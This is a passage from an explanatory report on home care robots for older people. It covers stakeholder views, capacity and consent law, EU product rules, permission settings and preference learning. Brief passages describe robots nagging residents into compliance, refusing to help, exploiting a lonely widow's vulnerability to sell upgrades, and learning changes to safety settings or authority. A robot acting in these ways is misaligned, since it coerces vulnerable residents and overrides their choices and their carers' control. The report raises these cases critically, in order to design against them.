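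The groups had fairly similar views on falls. Most participants would let Louis choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and whom it called, but not whether it called anyone. One Dutch formal carer suggested an alarm after he had spent ten minutes in the same spot. The groups never agreed on a threshold, and spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm.

Participants were less sure who in the family should have a say. In all three kinds of group, they often wanted Louis's sons to deal with him, even though his daughters-in-law do the cleaning and laundry. Some thought he would listen to his sons more readily, and others thought a blood relative had more right to be involved. Most wanted a doctor or other professional consulted before the family decided about the walking sticks. The relative who does most of the work may therefore not be the one the resident thinks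 should have a say, so an installer has to ask the resident who should.

### Persuasion and nagging

Participants liked persuasion but mostly wanted a person to do it. They doubted that a robot could explain, listen and try again as a good carer does, and many assumed that a person would mediate between the resident and the robot. The robot in the stories could do little more than speak a prompt or refuse a command. A robot running a current language model can give reasons and answer objections, so there is now less reason for this doubt.

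Older people and carers also worried that the robot would nag. A Dutch older participant imagined it standing beside her chair every half hour during a thrilling film, telling her to get up and walk. A British informal carer would accept one gentle reminder after forty minutes, but nothing like a car's seat-belt alarm. Another participant pointed out that the reminders wouldn't take into account whether a resident's leg hurt more than usual that day or whether she had a hangover. Draper and Sorell regard nagging as more than an irritation, because a robot that can repeat a reminder indefinitely can wear a resident down until she complies, which they consider coercion.

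People were more worried about the robot refusing to help. Several feared that Marie would become dehydrated if it wouldn't fetch her water, and Bedaf and colleagues conclude that if the two disagreed like this, the robot would eventually have to give in. But some people want to be pushed. One older participant, who had spent four months sitting in a chair, said it took a lot of persuasion to get up when you knew it was going to hurt, and thought the robot should be more forthright. The same number of reminders would not suit both her and the woman watching the film.

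Carers did not always correctly predict what older people would say. Informal and formal carers often described them as stubborn or resistant to change, and one Dutch informal carer expected his father to just say "switch that device off". The older participants mostly accepted the robot's presence and discussed how it should behave. They may have been unusually open to it, though, since many came from the project's user panels.

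The focus groups have other limits. Participants discussed invented residents and abilities the robot did not yet have. Some had met the robot earlier in the project, but the Birmingham groups saw only a short video. The researchers wrote the stories to bring their own six values into conflict and then searched the transcripts for those values, so finding them is weak evidence that the list is complete. In some groups, one speaker drowned out the others. About four in five participants were women, and there were only ten British carers. Every story was about someone living alone, so none covered couples. Because the groups met separately, the study shows how people think they would negotiate with a parent or a client, which may differ from how they actually do it.

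### What other studies add

Most other research on this question also records opinions about robots that people have to imagine. *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* (Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues, 2023) instead reports the opinions of people who had met one. In Poland, 48 older people who attended day centres and 53 professional caregivers, some of them still students, spent 60 to 90 minutes in groups with a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with a humanoid upper body. They then rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For "The older person should have control over the robot", the older people averaged 4.6 and the caregivers 4.2. Both groups agreed with the statement, although the difference between them was statistically significant.

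That gap needs cautious reading, because the older people gave higher ratings to most of the statements, including one that lets the robot inform a relative or caregiver about their behaviour or health problems (4.7 against 4.4). They were also more in favour of a robot switching itself back on some time after its owner had switched it off. They may have wanted both more control and more protection, or they may just have been more enthusiastic or readier to agree with any statement. Respondents never had to choose between control and safety. In *A multi-perspective evaluation of a service robot for seniors* (Bedaf, Marti and colleagues, 2017), ten older adults acted out a scenario with a service robot, which is more realistic than a demonstration but still not the same as living with one.

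Chen and Chou (2026), in *Integrated Home Service Robots for Ageing in Place*, looked at why people in different roles want the same functions. From 30 interviews in Taiwan, they selected six for close analysis: two older people, two relatives and two care workers, with one relatively supportive and one relatively resistant person in each pair. People in all three roles valued medication reminders, health monitoring and safety alerts. The care workers wanted to spot trouble early and fit the robot into their work, and one described a client who didn't answer the door and turned out to have fallen. The relatives wanted reassurance while they were out. The older people wanted to keep control of their days, and one thought a robot that moved about would be dangerous. These interviews show that a household can agree on a function while disagreeing about its purpose. Everyone may want a medication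 reminder, for instance, without agreeing on who should hear about a missed tablet. Because the six people were chosen for contrast, the interviews can't show how common any of these views is.

Some families don't want the robot at all. AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025), in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, interviewed 20 Muslim adults who were caring for a parent, for an average of 27 hours a week. The interviewer described Dahlia, a 70-year-old widow whose three children use a robot to help look after her. Eighteen of the 20 strongly opposed using a robot, even for a few hours and whatever the task. They feared breakdowns and loneliness, but their main reason was that children owe their parents care in person. If the children couldn't provide all the care themselves, several would rather hire a carer or even choose a nursing home, where there would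 at least be people. The other two participants would accept a robot for physical chores as long as the children kept visiting.

AboJabel and Abo-Rass recommend programmes to improve caregivers' knowledge of technology and reduce their negative attitudes. Most interviewees had never heard of care robots, so information might ease their fear of breakdowns. It is less likely to change the view that handing a mother over to a machine means abandoning her, because that objection is moral and has little to do with how the machine works. The study didn't include the parents' own views, which might differ, especially about the nursing home.

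Distance changes what a family needs. For *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children living in Europe, 22 of whom had parents in China. The interviews covered wearable devices, sensors, cameras and one robot. A couple of participants would install monitoring secretly or against a parent's wishes if the parent became very dependent, and one of them planned to tell his mother when the time was right. Many others called secret installation disrespectful. One imagined his parents objecting even to sharing their heart rate: "You are my child, not my doctor."

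Another participant suspected that if his parents refused a robot, they would only be trying not to be a burden. He may have been right, but a child who reasons this way can treat any refusal as consent. The parents weren't there to say what they meant, and most of the interviewees were describing what they might do in future. Some also worried about what the gift would mean. One man thought his parents would take a robot as a sign that he no longer wanted to look after them.

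When something goes wrong, relatives may not decide as they said they would in advance. For *Caregiver decision-making concerning involuntary treatment in dementia care at home*, Moermans, Mengelers and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had cared for 13 relatives with dementia, asking about past events that did not involve robots. All ten valued both autonomy and safety, and they supported the person's autonomy as long as nothing serious went wrong. At some point, often after an injury or a visit from the police, safety outweighed the person's wishes. In nine of the 13 cases the person had been washed by force, and in six, locked in the house. Fear of blame added to the pressure on the carers. Some relatives still accepted the risk of wandering because they thought a locked door would take away too much of the person's dignity.

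The recruiters looked for families with this kind of dilemma, so the numbers don't measure how often it arises. Dementia can also remove the capacity to make a decision, which Louis still has. Even so, his family followed the same pattern when they demanded the alert after his long fall. A robot set up from interviews held in a quiet month may follow instructions that the family will reject after the first emergency.

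### An interview to hold before the robot arrives

The following procedure is a proposal. It draws on these studies, but none of them tested it.

1. **See the resident first, alone and in person.** Draper and Sorell recommend individual, face-to-face meetings. Marie misleads her nurse about walking, and a parent may hide a wish to avoid being a burden, so the interviewer should promise not to pass on answers without permission. Show her the robot, or at least a film of it, and ask whether she wants one at all. In a couple, see each partner separately.
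2. **Then see the carers one at a time.** Include everyone who gives regular care, everyone who would receive the robot's messages and anyone who would hold its password. For Louis, that means the daughters-in-law as well as the sons. Ask him whose opinion he wants to count, and about what.
3. **Ask about events.** Almost everybody says that autonomy and safety matter, so asking about values in general reveals little. Moermans and colleagues asked relatives about the first time their opinion on safety differed from that of the person they cared for, how they dealt with it and what happened next. Put the same question to the resident.
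4. **Take everyone through the same situations.** Ask the carers to guess the resident's answers too. A wrong guess shows where a carer would be a poor stand-in for her.
5. **Bring people together last.** Discuss only the differences that the resident has agreed to raise, and let her speak first. A joint meeting gives people a chance to find a compromise, such as a trial of the fishing forum, but it also gives the loudest person an advantage.

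The situations should come from the household's own recent past where possible. These would suit most homes:

| Situation | Questions for the resident | Questions for carers |
|---|---|---|
| A fall | How long do you want to try to get up by yourself? Whom should the robot call, and whom should it not tell? | Who could come, and at what hours? What would you do if you heard about a fall that needed no help? |
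| An ignored reminder | How many times may the robot ask again? When should it keep quiet? | Which missed tablets or exercises would need a person to step in? |
| A task the resident can partly do | When do you want the robot to do it, and when would you like encouragement to do it yourself? | What do you do now when she asks you? |
| A pastime that others dislike | What do you enjoy about it? Would you accept any limit? | Does it cost you time or money, or do you just disapprove? |
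| A visit or personal care | When should the robot leave the room or stop recording? | What would you object to its recording about you? |

The interviewer should write down who gave each answer and whether it concerns the resident's own life or the carer's time. If Louis says thirty minutes and his daughter-in-law says none, the record should show that disagreement, because averaging the answers to fifteen would produce a setting nobody asked for. The interviewer should repeat the questions after a few weeks with the robot, and again after any serious incident, once people have calmed down.

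## Setting consent, authority and fixed limits before installation

After the interview, the installer has a record of what Louis, his family and his carers want. Somebody must then turn it into permissions that set who may tell the robot to do what, and which of its rules it may never revise by learning. Most of this depends on whether Louis has the capacity to make the decisions himself. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, offered their autonomy-first framework only for older people with capacity, so an installer needs a different approach when capacity is in doubt.

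### Capacity for one decision at a time

A person has or lacks decision-making capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, not in general. A resident might be able to decide where her cups go but not whether to change her tablets, and she might be able to make a decision in the morning that she can't make late at night. If an installer records only that she has dementia, the robot has almost no basis for determining whose instructions to follow.

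In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs these decisions through five principles:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes that he lacks it.
2. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that he is unable to decide.
4. Anything that others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in his best interests.
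5. Before acting, they must consider whether they could achieve the purpose as effectively in a way that restricts him less.

The presumption of capacity is rebuttable, as Chantler (2021) explains in *A Practical Guide to Assessing Mental Capacity*, but Louis doesn't have to prove that he has capacity, and his poker losses don't show that he lacks it. Practicable help might mean checking his hearing aid, letting him set off a trial alert to see what happens, and talking to him without his daughters-in-law in the room.

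LAG's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the four parts of the test. The person has to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Someone who fails any one part lacks capacity, but only if the failure results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Retaining the information for a few minutes can be enough. For the fall alert, Louis would need to understand that he might lie injured and unable to reach anyone, when the robot would call, and who would find out. An assessor could ask him what would happen if he fell and couldn't get up. If he answered that he would lie there until morning, and would rather do that than have the family round every week, he would have understood and weighed the matter, even if the assessor disliked his answer.

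According to Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity*, the assessor should usually be the family member or professional who would be responsible for the decision. That is sensible for everyday care, but in a dispute over the alert, the daughter-in-law who wants it could end up judging whether Louis is able to refuse it. When a setting is contested, someone with no stake in the outcome should assess capacity, such as a social worker from outside the case. The robot shouldn't assess capacity. If it notices that a resident seems unusually confused, that is a reason for a person to talk to them.

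### What relatives and attorneys may decide

In England and Wales, next of kin have no automatic power to decide for an older relative, though many families assume they do. They can make everyday care decisions for someone who lacks capacity, in that person's best interests, and the Court of Protection can settle serious disputes. While Louis has capacity, his daughters-in-law have no authority over his robot unless he gives it to them.

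Louis can formally appoint others to decide for him by making a lasting power of attorney while he has capacity. There are two kinds, and the attorneys must register either before using it. A power over property and money can take effect while Louis still has capacity, if he permits it. A power over health and welfare takes effect only when he lacks capacity for the decision in question. A son with a registered welfare power therefore could not set the fall alert while Louis can still make that decision, and he should not automatically receive the robot's password.

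If Louis later lost capacity for that decision, the son could make it, but only in Louis's best interests and within any restrictions Louis had written into the power. He could restrain his father only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to it. Restraint legally includes restricting someone's movement even if he doesn't resist, so taking away a man's walking sticks could well count. An attorney also cannot authorise depriving someone of liberty, for instance by having a robot keep him permanently indoors.

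The last two principles can conflict. Medical Protection's *MCA general principles*, written for doctors, advises that a person's best interests may occasionally require an option that is not the least restrictive, and that decision-makers must apply both principles every time. Suppose a woman who lacks capacity to judge the danger keeps leaving the gas on. A spoken reminder restricts her least, but if she ignores it, it may be in her best interests for the robot to turn off the gas.

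### Best interests or will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means the standing to make decisions that count in law, whatever a person's mental abilities. States must give people the support they need to use it, and safeguards must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences". In supported decision-making, people the resident trusts explain the choices and help her express an answer, but she makes the decision.

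In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention went further and called on states to replace systems in which one person decides for another. It said that when serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on the person's best interests.

The two standards can lead to different settings. For example, a woman with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she wants a camera in her sitting room. All her life she drew the curtains at dusk and hated having her photograph taken. A best-interests decision-maker has to consider this but may decide that her safety matters more. Under the committee's approach, her history would largely settle the matter, and there would be no camera.

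The committee objected that capacity tests are applied mainly to disabled people, and that they assume an assessor can accurately judge what is happening in another person's mind. Defenders of the Act reply that some people cannot reach a decision even with excellent support. If a supporter's guess then counts as the person's own will, it becomes harder to tell who decided and to catch a supporter who is acting in his own interest. A person's "will and preferences" can also conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler takes a person's will to be her settled values and her preferences to be what she is inclined to do now, and in dementia the two often differ.

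In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court narrowed the gap by holding that decision-makers should consider best interests from the patient's own point of view, although the patient's wishes still don't bind them. An installer in England has to follow the Act, but it doesn't prevent him from asking the resident to choose her own supporters or from recording evidence of what she would want. The Act's advantage is that people must acknowledge when someone else is deciding, and the robot's records should likewise name that person.

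### When capacity comes and goes

Infections can cause delirium in older people, so Louis may have lacked capacity for some decisions while he was in bed with a bladder infection. His family were making plans for his robot at that time. The Act requires decision-makers to consider whether a person is likely to regain capacity, and a decision about poker can wait a week. Any setting that others make during such an illness should expire when he recovers.

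Consent also needs renewing when a resident's capacity is slowly declining. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Sirizi, Sabet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies whose participants included 284 older people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. People with cognitive impairment and their carers feared that robots would collect health information without proper consent, and some participants felt that a robot was watching them even when it was inactive. Several of the studies were very small or showed people a robot only briefly. Still, a signature on installation day would do little for someone who has forgotten signing and now finds a robot watching her. The installer should ask for consent again on fixed dates, after a hospital stay and whenever an update adds a function. The robot can also ask before it acts, such as before it enters the bedroom.

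A prior agreement is useful while the resident still has decision-making capacity. In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) argue that holding people to agreements they willingly made does not undermine their autonomy. They want the policy for placing a robot in a home to include a well-understood agreement. But an agreement to cooperate with a robot doesn't allow anyone to use force. If Marie stops keeping her side of the agreement, the provider can renegotiate or take the robot back.

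Advance instructions have less legal force than people tend to expect. In England and Wales, an advance decision binds others only when it refuses medical treatment. Decision-makers must take a note about robots into account, but they may depart from it. Someone who wants more protection can put an instruction into a lasting power of attorney, such as one forbidding her attorneys to allow a camera in her bedroom. This limits the attorneys' authority but doesn't directly bind anyone else.

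Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia agreed to let a robot help her wash, and two years later she shouts and pushes it away. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the values a person lived by should still govern after dementia has left her unable to grasp them. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that the person who exists now would bear the consequences, and that her earlier self couldn't have known what this life would be like. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska pointed out that many people with dementia still value things, even when they can no longer plan how to get them.

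When a robot is providing the care, the woman's present refusal should normally prevail over her earlier agreement. She agreed to accept help, but not to let a machine hold her still, and a person can usually wash her instead. Draper and Sorell also warn that using force on people who lack capacity can make them frightened and distrustful of the services meant to help them. An earlier refusal should last longer than an earlier agreement, so if she once ruled out a bedroom camera, her failure to notice one now does not count as consent.

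When a resident refuses help, the robot stops, and a carer looks for an ordinary cause such as pain or cold water. Somebody then assesses her capacity to make this decision. If she has it, her refusal settles the matter. If she lacks it, her attorney or the person responsible for her care decides, records the reasons, looks for a gentler arrangement and sets a date to review it. If she keeps objecting, the robot should give up that task.

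### Partners and visitors

One adult cannot consent on behalf of another just because they share a house. If Louis had a wife, his agreement to a camera in the sitting room wouldn't cover her, and his attorney would have no authority over her. The robot should record in shared rooms only if both partners agree, and should stop recording if either asks. Neither partner should be able to cancel the other's medication reminders. If one partner wants fall detection but the other refuses a camera, a sensor worn by the first may satisfy both.

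Visitors can't reasonably be expected to read a privacy notice at the door, but the robot can tell them that it has a camera, show clearly when it is recording, and by default store neither their faces nor their conversation. A paid carer is less free to leave than a friend, so her employer should agree the terms for recording with the resident before her first visit. Turning off the camera during personal care protects both the carer and the resident. European and British data protection law exempts purely household activities, but a manufacturer or care company that receives the recordings can't rely on that exemption.

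### What the law requires of the maker

Makers have their own duties. The rules described here apply to robots sold in the European Union. England and Wales have separate product law.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of distorting that person's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A companion robot that played on a widow's loneliness to sell her upgrades she couldn't afford would clearly fall under the ban. The ban probably wouldn't cover a robot that nagged Marie to walk to the window, since the walk is good for her ulcers.

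In July 2026 the European Union exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply to high-risk AI in machines, and the article that bans exploitation is not among them. Read literally, the ban covers a robot's sales talk but may not cover AI that performs a safety function in the same robot. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended to permit exploitation there, and a manufacturer would be rash to rely on the gap.

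Those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. There is no transitional phase, as DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains, so makers have to follow the old directive until the day before. The regulation covers "self-evolving" behaviour, which includes behaviour that a machine changes by learning. The maker of such a robot must:

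- include in the risk assessment the hazards that its learning could foreseeably create;
- prevent the robot or its operators from changing settings or rules, including while it learns, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation;
- keep the robot within its defined task and movement space;
- make it possible to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe;
- enable it to record how safety software reaches its decisions, and keep each record for a year;
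- where relevant, have it tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is going to do and why.

The safety records exist only to let a national authority check compliance, so the regulation gives Louis and his family no right to read them. The maker also faces a stricter assessment procedure if a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function.

Some home robots may not be covered by these rules. The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use where EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description, and the maker of a robot that fetches drinks might argue that it does too. That would be much harder to argue for a robot that lifts people.

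ISO 13482 is a voluntary international standard whose 2014 edition was for personal care robots (DIN, *Robotics*, 2024). Its replacement, described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and a final draft had reached the approval phase by mid-2026. The replacement deals with physical contact between people and robots but excludes medical applications. Makers have little detailed guidance on learning so far. Harmonised standards on AI would give them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Machinery Regulation, but EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that these standards are not yet available.

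Product law mainly covers hazards that the machine itself creates, so it restricts what a robot may learn about how hard to grip Louis's arm as he stands up. But Louis falls because of his weak leg, so the law probably doesn't set how long the robot waits before calling someone after a fall, and it doesn't determine which relative is told. The household has to set those limits.

### Rules that learning may not change

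A fixed limit is a rule that the robot may not change through learning in the home, though people with the right authority can. Suppose Louis sets the robot to alert his daughters-in-law if he is still down fifteen minutes after a fall, and he usually gets up within four. A robot that optimised the delay might cut it to six minutes and alert them to falls he had meant to keep to himself. If he became slower and the robot learned to wait forty minutes, he could lie injured for most of that time. The robot may tell him that he has been taking longer to get up and suggest a review, but the delay stays at fifteen minutes until he changes it.

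In every home, learning should never change the stop command, the maximum force and speed, prescribed doses, where the robot may record, who receives information or who holds authority. Otherwise, if a daughter-in-law gives the robot orders every Tuesday and nobody objects, it might infer that she is in charge. Designers should store these limits separately from whatever the robot learns, as explicit rules that somebody can formally check before use.

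Anyone in the home, including a visitor, should be able to stop the robot from moving, but this does not give a visitor authority over its settings. The Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop that is available at all times.

### A permission table for Louis

The table covers the case where Louis has capacity for all five decisions and has agreed to an alert once he has been on the floor for fifteen minutes. Suspending a rule switches it off for a limited time. Anyone allowed to see a rule can also see the information the robot collects under it. The robot tells Louis about every change, including any made by whoever holds its password. If he loses capacity for one decision, authority passes only for that decision, either to his attorney or, if he has none, to whoever is responsible for that part of his care.

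| Rule | Who may set it | Who may change it | Who may suspend it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fall alerts:** call a named person after fifteen minutes | Louis, once that person has agreed to answer | Louis. The named person may withdraw, and the robot then tells Louis at once. Learning may not change it. | Louis, for a period he states | Louis sees everything. The named person sees only the alerts sent to them. His daughters-in-law see nothing unless he adds them. |
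| **Poker:** a ceiling on stakes, if he wants one | Louis | Louis. He may choose in advance that any increase waits until the next day. Learning may not change it. | Louis, after the same wait | Louis |
| **Walking aids:** whether the robot brings the sticks or the frame | Louis, with advice from a physiotherapist | Louis. The robot may learn where he leaves them, but not which one he is allowed. | Louis, who may refuse either aid or silence the reminders | Louis, and the physiotherapist if he agrees |
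| **Medication:** what he takes and when the robot reminds him | His doctor sets the prescription with his consent. Louis sets the style of the reminders. | His doctor, with his consent, for doses and times; Louis for wording and repeats. Learning may not change doses or times. | Louis may decline a tablet or silence a reminder. Relatives may not suspend either. | Louis and his doctor. Others hear of missed tablets only if he names them. |
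| **Cup placement:** which shelf | Anyone who uses the kitchen | Anyone who uses the kitchen, and the robot by learning, below a height that Louis has set. His own correction takes priority. | Anyone who uses the kitchen | Anyone who uses the kitchen |

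## Learning a household's routines and preferences

Louis's permission table leaves his robot a few things to learn, such as where he puts his sticks and which shelf the cups go on. To learn them, the robot has to observe what people do and say, estimate what they want, apply that estimate to new situations, and ask when it is too unsure to act. Mistakes at one stage carry over to the next. If the robot doesn't notice that it was a daughter-in-law who moved a cup, it will conclude that Louis prefers the shelf she chose, and it may then be too confident to ask him.

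### Estimating a preference from choices

Suppose the robot puts Louis's mug away every evening, either beside the kettle (option A) or on the low shelf (option B). One evening it uses the shelf, and Louis moves the mug to the kettle. He probably prefers it there, although he may only have been about to make tea. Designers usually handle this kind of doubt by assuming that people tend to choose what they like better, and that they do so more reliably when they like it a lot better. The standard formula is:

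P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that Louis chooses A when he could have either. R(A) and R(B) are "rewards", numbers that stand for how much he likes each option. Nobody can observe them directly, and only the difference between them matters. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The symbol b measures how closely his choices follow his preferences. If b is zero, he is equally likely to choose either option, and if b is very large, he almost always picks the one he likes better. With b at 1.39, he chooses the better option 80 per cent of the time when the difference in reward is 1, and 94 per cent of the time when it is 2.

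The formula covers more than choices between two things. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a robot can interpret many kinds of behaviour as choices, including behaviour that nobody meant as a message. Someone who demonstrates a movement has chosen it from all the movements they could have made, and someone who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what people in the household prefer, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

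The robot often has to guess what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the estimate. If the robot assumes that Louis still has his sticks, for example, it will misread his use of the frame.

To get from a choice back to a preference, the robot uses Bayes' rule. It starts with two hypotheses, that Louis prefers the kettle and that he prefers the shelf, and gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose that his choices match his true preference 80 per cent of the time. He then moves the mug to the kettle. The robot multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that choice if the hypothesis is true, and divides by the total:

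(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

If he makes the same choice on three evenings, the starting probabilities cancel out and the sum becomes:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 0.985

Three consistent choices raise the robot's confidence from 50 to 98.5 per cent, and one choice the other way would then lower it to 94 per cent.

That is a lot of confidence to draw from three evenings, and it depends on the choices being independent. If the low shelf was full all week, Louis had the same reason to put the mug by the kettle each time, and the three choices provide little more evidence than one. The robot has also considered only two possibilities, that Louis prefers the shelf or that he prefers the spot by the kettle. He may not care where the mug goes, in which case three matching choices would mean nothing, but the calculation would still favor one of the two places.

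Age and illness can also make preferences harder to infer. The formula contains b only as a multiplier of the difference in reward, so choices alone cannot separate the two. A man with a tremor who cares strongly where his mug goes but often misses the spot would produce the same data as a man with steady hands who only slightly prefers that spot. A robot that assumed everyone's hands were equally steady would conclude that frail people have weaker preferences. It could avoid this mistake by letting the man with the tremor choose in a way it doesn't affect, such as by speaking.

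The model also assumes that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model allows for mistakes but does not, by itself, describe someone who is still learning or trying things out. A woman in her first week with a walking frame may leave it somewhere different every night because she hasn't found a good place for it. The paper adds the assumption that a person's idea of what suits them improves over time. In a home, a simple equivalent would be for the robot to give less weight to choices made just after a change, such as a return from hospital.

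### Comparing the kinds of evidence

A robot in a home can learn from several kinds of behaviour, and they differ in how much work they ask of the resident.

| Evidence | What it shows best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: a person does the task or guides the robot's arm through it | How to do something that is hard to put into words | People can only show what their bodies allow. |
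| Physical correction: a person pushes or redirects the robot | That the new movement is better than the one it replaced | It may be a quick rescue, far from what the person would ideally want. |
| Pairwise choice: a person picks one of two options | Which of the two the person likes better | Many comparisons are tiring, and both options may be bad. |
| Spoken instruction | Reasons, conditions and exceptions | Words such as "slow" mean different things to different people. |
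| Passive observation | What usually happens, and when | It shows what people do, which may not be what they want. |

A robot can learn from both how and when a person corrects it. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it picked things up and put them down. Their method treats each correction as a sign that the person prefers the new path to the one the robot had planned. It also uses the moments before the correction, assuming that the person liked the robot's behaviour less and less until they stepped in. How people corrected the arm was particularly good evidence of where they wanted the object to go, while the timing of their corrections was better for predicting when they would next step in, with an average error of about a second in one set of tests. The method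 worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not learned from.

The Yale work tested what a robot could infer from corrections, but has not yet shown that a robot would behave better as a result. Its use of timing also needs care with frail people. If a resident takes four seconds to raise her arm, the robot should look for the mistake four seconds earlier. If she can't reach the robot at all, it will record no corrections, and it must not treat their absence as approval.

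Speech is often the easiest way for disabled people to teach a robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, aged 45 on average, how a robot should behave while fetching things in a kitchen. The participants watched videos of a Stretch robot and used three methods to give their views on its speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method required 153 pairwise comparisons, and participants had completed only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after half an hour.

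Participants found free comments less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though commenting took two minutes longer. The comparison put pairwise choices at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a system that picked the most informative pairs would need fewer of them. Shankar and colleagues argue that even such a system would need too many choices for this group. All ten participants could speak or type and had little or no cognitive impairment, so the results may not extend to someone whose stroke has affected her speech.

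People would also rather describe the touch they want than set numbers for it. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), a robot rested its arm against participants' arms or abdomens, and ten of the 11 preferred describing how the contact felt to specifying how much to change its strength. They were aged 21 to 28 and had no mobility limitations. Descriptions are less precise than numbers, and that matters more on an older person's thin skin, so the maximum force should stay fixed whatever the person says.

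### Turning examples into rules

A robot cannot watch Louis put away every object he owns, so it has to generalise. *TidyBot* (2023), an early and influential system, used a language model to summarise a few examples of where a person keeps things. In one case described in the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model summarised these examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot could then put away clothes it had no example for. It tidied real test scenes with a success rate of 85 per cent.

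The summary is reasonable, but the four examples don't prove it. The owner might instead keep casual clothes in the drawer and smart ones in the closet. Both rules fit the examples, but they put a white dress shirt in different places. More examples of light-coloured socks wouldn't show which rule is right, since both put them in the drawer. A robot that considered both rules would identify the shirt as the item worth asking about.

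Newer systems get their rules from conversation. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the user in a limited number of messages, then writes a numbered list of rules for a kitchen and home robot. Its instructions call for complete, specific rules and give "Always serve drinks cold, never hot" as an example. That style makes the rules easy to follow but encourages the system to leave out exceptions, even though someone who says she likes cold drinks may mean only in summer.

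In Shankar and colleagues' system, a language model uses each person's comments to work out a default, any exceptions and a reason for each. One rule might be to stay at a medium distance but keep further away when approaching a woman from the side, because she said that this made her uncomfortable. The system then turns the rules into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a setting. Going straight from comments to trees caused severe logical errors in pilot tests, so the model first sorts the comments using a framework from occupational therapy. Two experts checked the trees against all 42 resulting beliefs and found that the trees followed every one.

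A second language model also checks the structure of ten versions of the trees, and the system calls for a human if none of them is perfect. A tree with a perfect structure can still contain the wrong preference, so the participants also reviewed their own rules, and most thought they were appropriate. A resident should be able to review her rules too, in words she can follow. The stated reason for a rule is especially useful because she can correct it. Suppose the robot keeps its distance "because you are nervous of it", but she only wants room for her wheelchair. She can say so, and the robot can then come closer when she is in bed.

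### Deciding when to ask

The robot could ask Louis about everything, but he would soon switch it off. A simple rule compares the expected damage from a mistake with the nuisance of a question. The robot should ask when:

chance of error × harm of error > cost of the question

Suppose that asking a question does 1 unit of harm and making a mistake does 10. After seeing Louis choose once, the robot has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The expected harm of acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the harm of asking, so it asks. After three consistent choices, the chance of error falls to about 1.5 per cent and the expected harm to 0.15, so it acts. If a mistake would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm after three choices would still be about 1.5, so the robot would ask.

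When a robot decides whether to ask a resident about a preference, it should count the harm from every repetition of a mistake until somebody corrects it. Waking a resident too early might do only 1 unit of harm on one morning, which hardly seems worth a question. But if she never complains and the robot does it for a hundred mornings, the total is 100, and the robot should have asked even if it was 98.5 per cent sure of the right time.

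With enough evidence, though, the rule lets the robot do almost anything without asking. A fourth consistent choice would cut the chance of error to about 0.4 per cent, and the robot would stop asking even when a mistake would have a harm of 100. That is acceptable for a mug but not for deciding who hears about Louis's falls, so fixed limits have to sit outside the calculation instead of appearing in it as very large harms. Somebody also has to choose the numbers. The burden of a question depends on the person and the moment, and the woman who doesn't want to get up during a thrilling film would set it high until the film ended.

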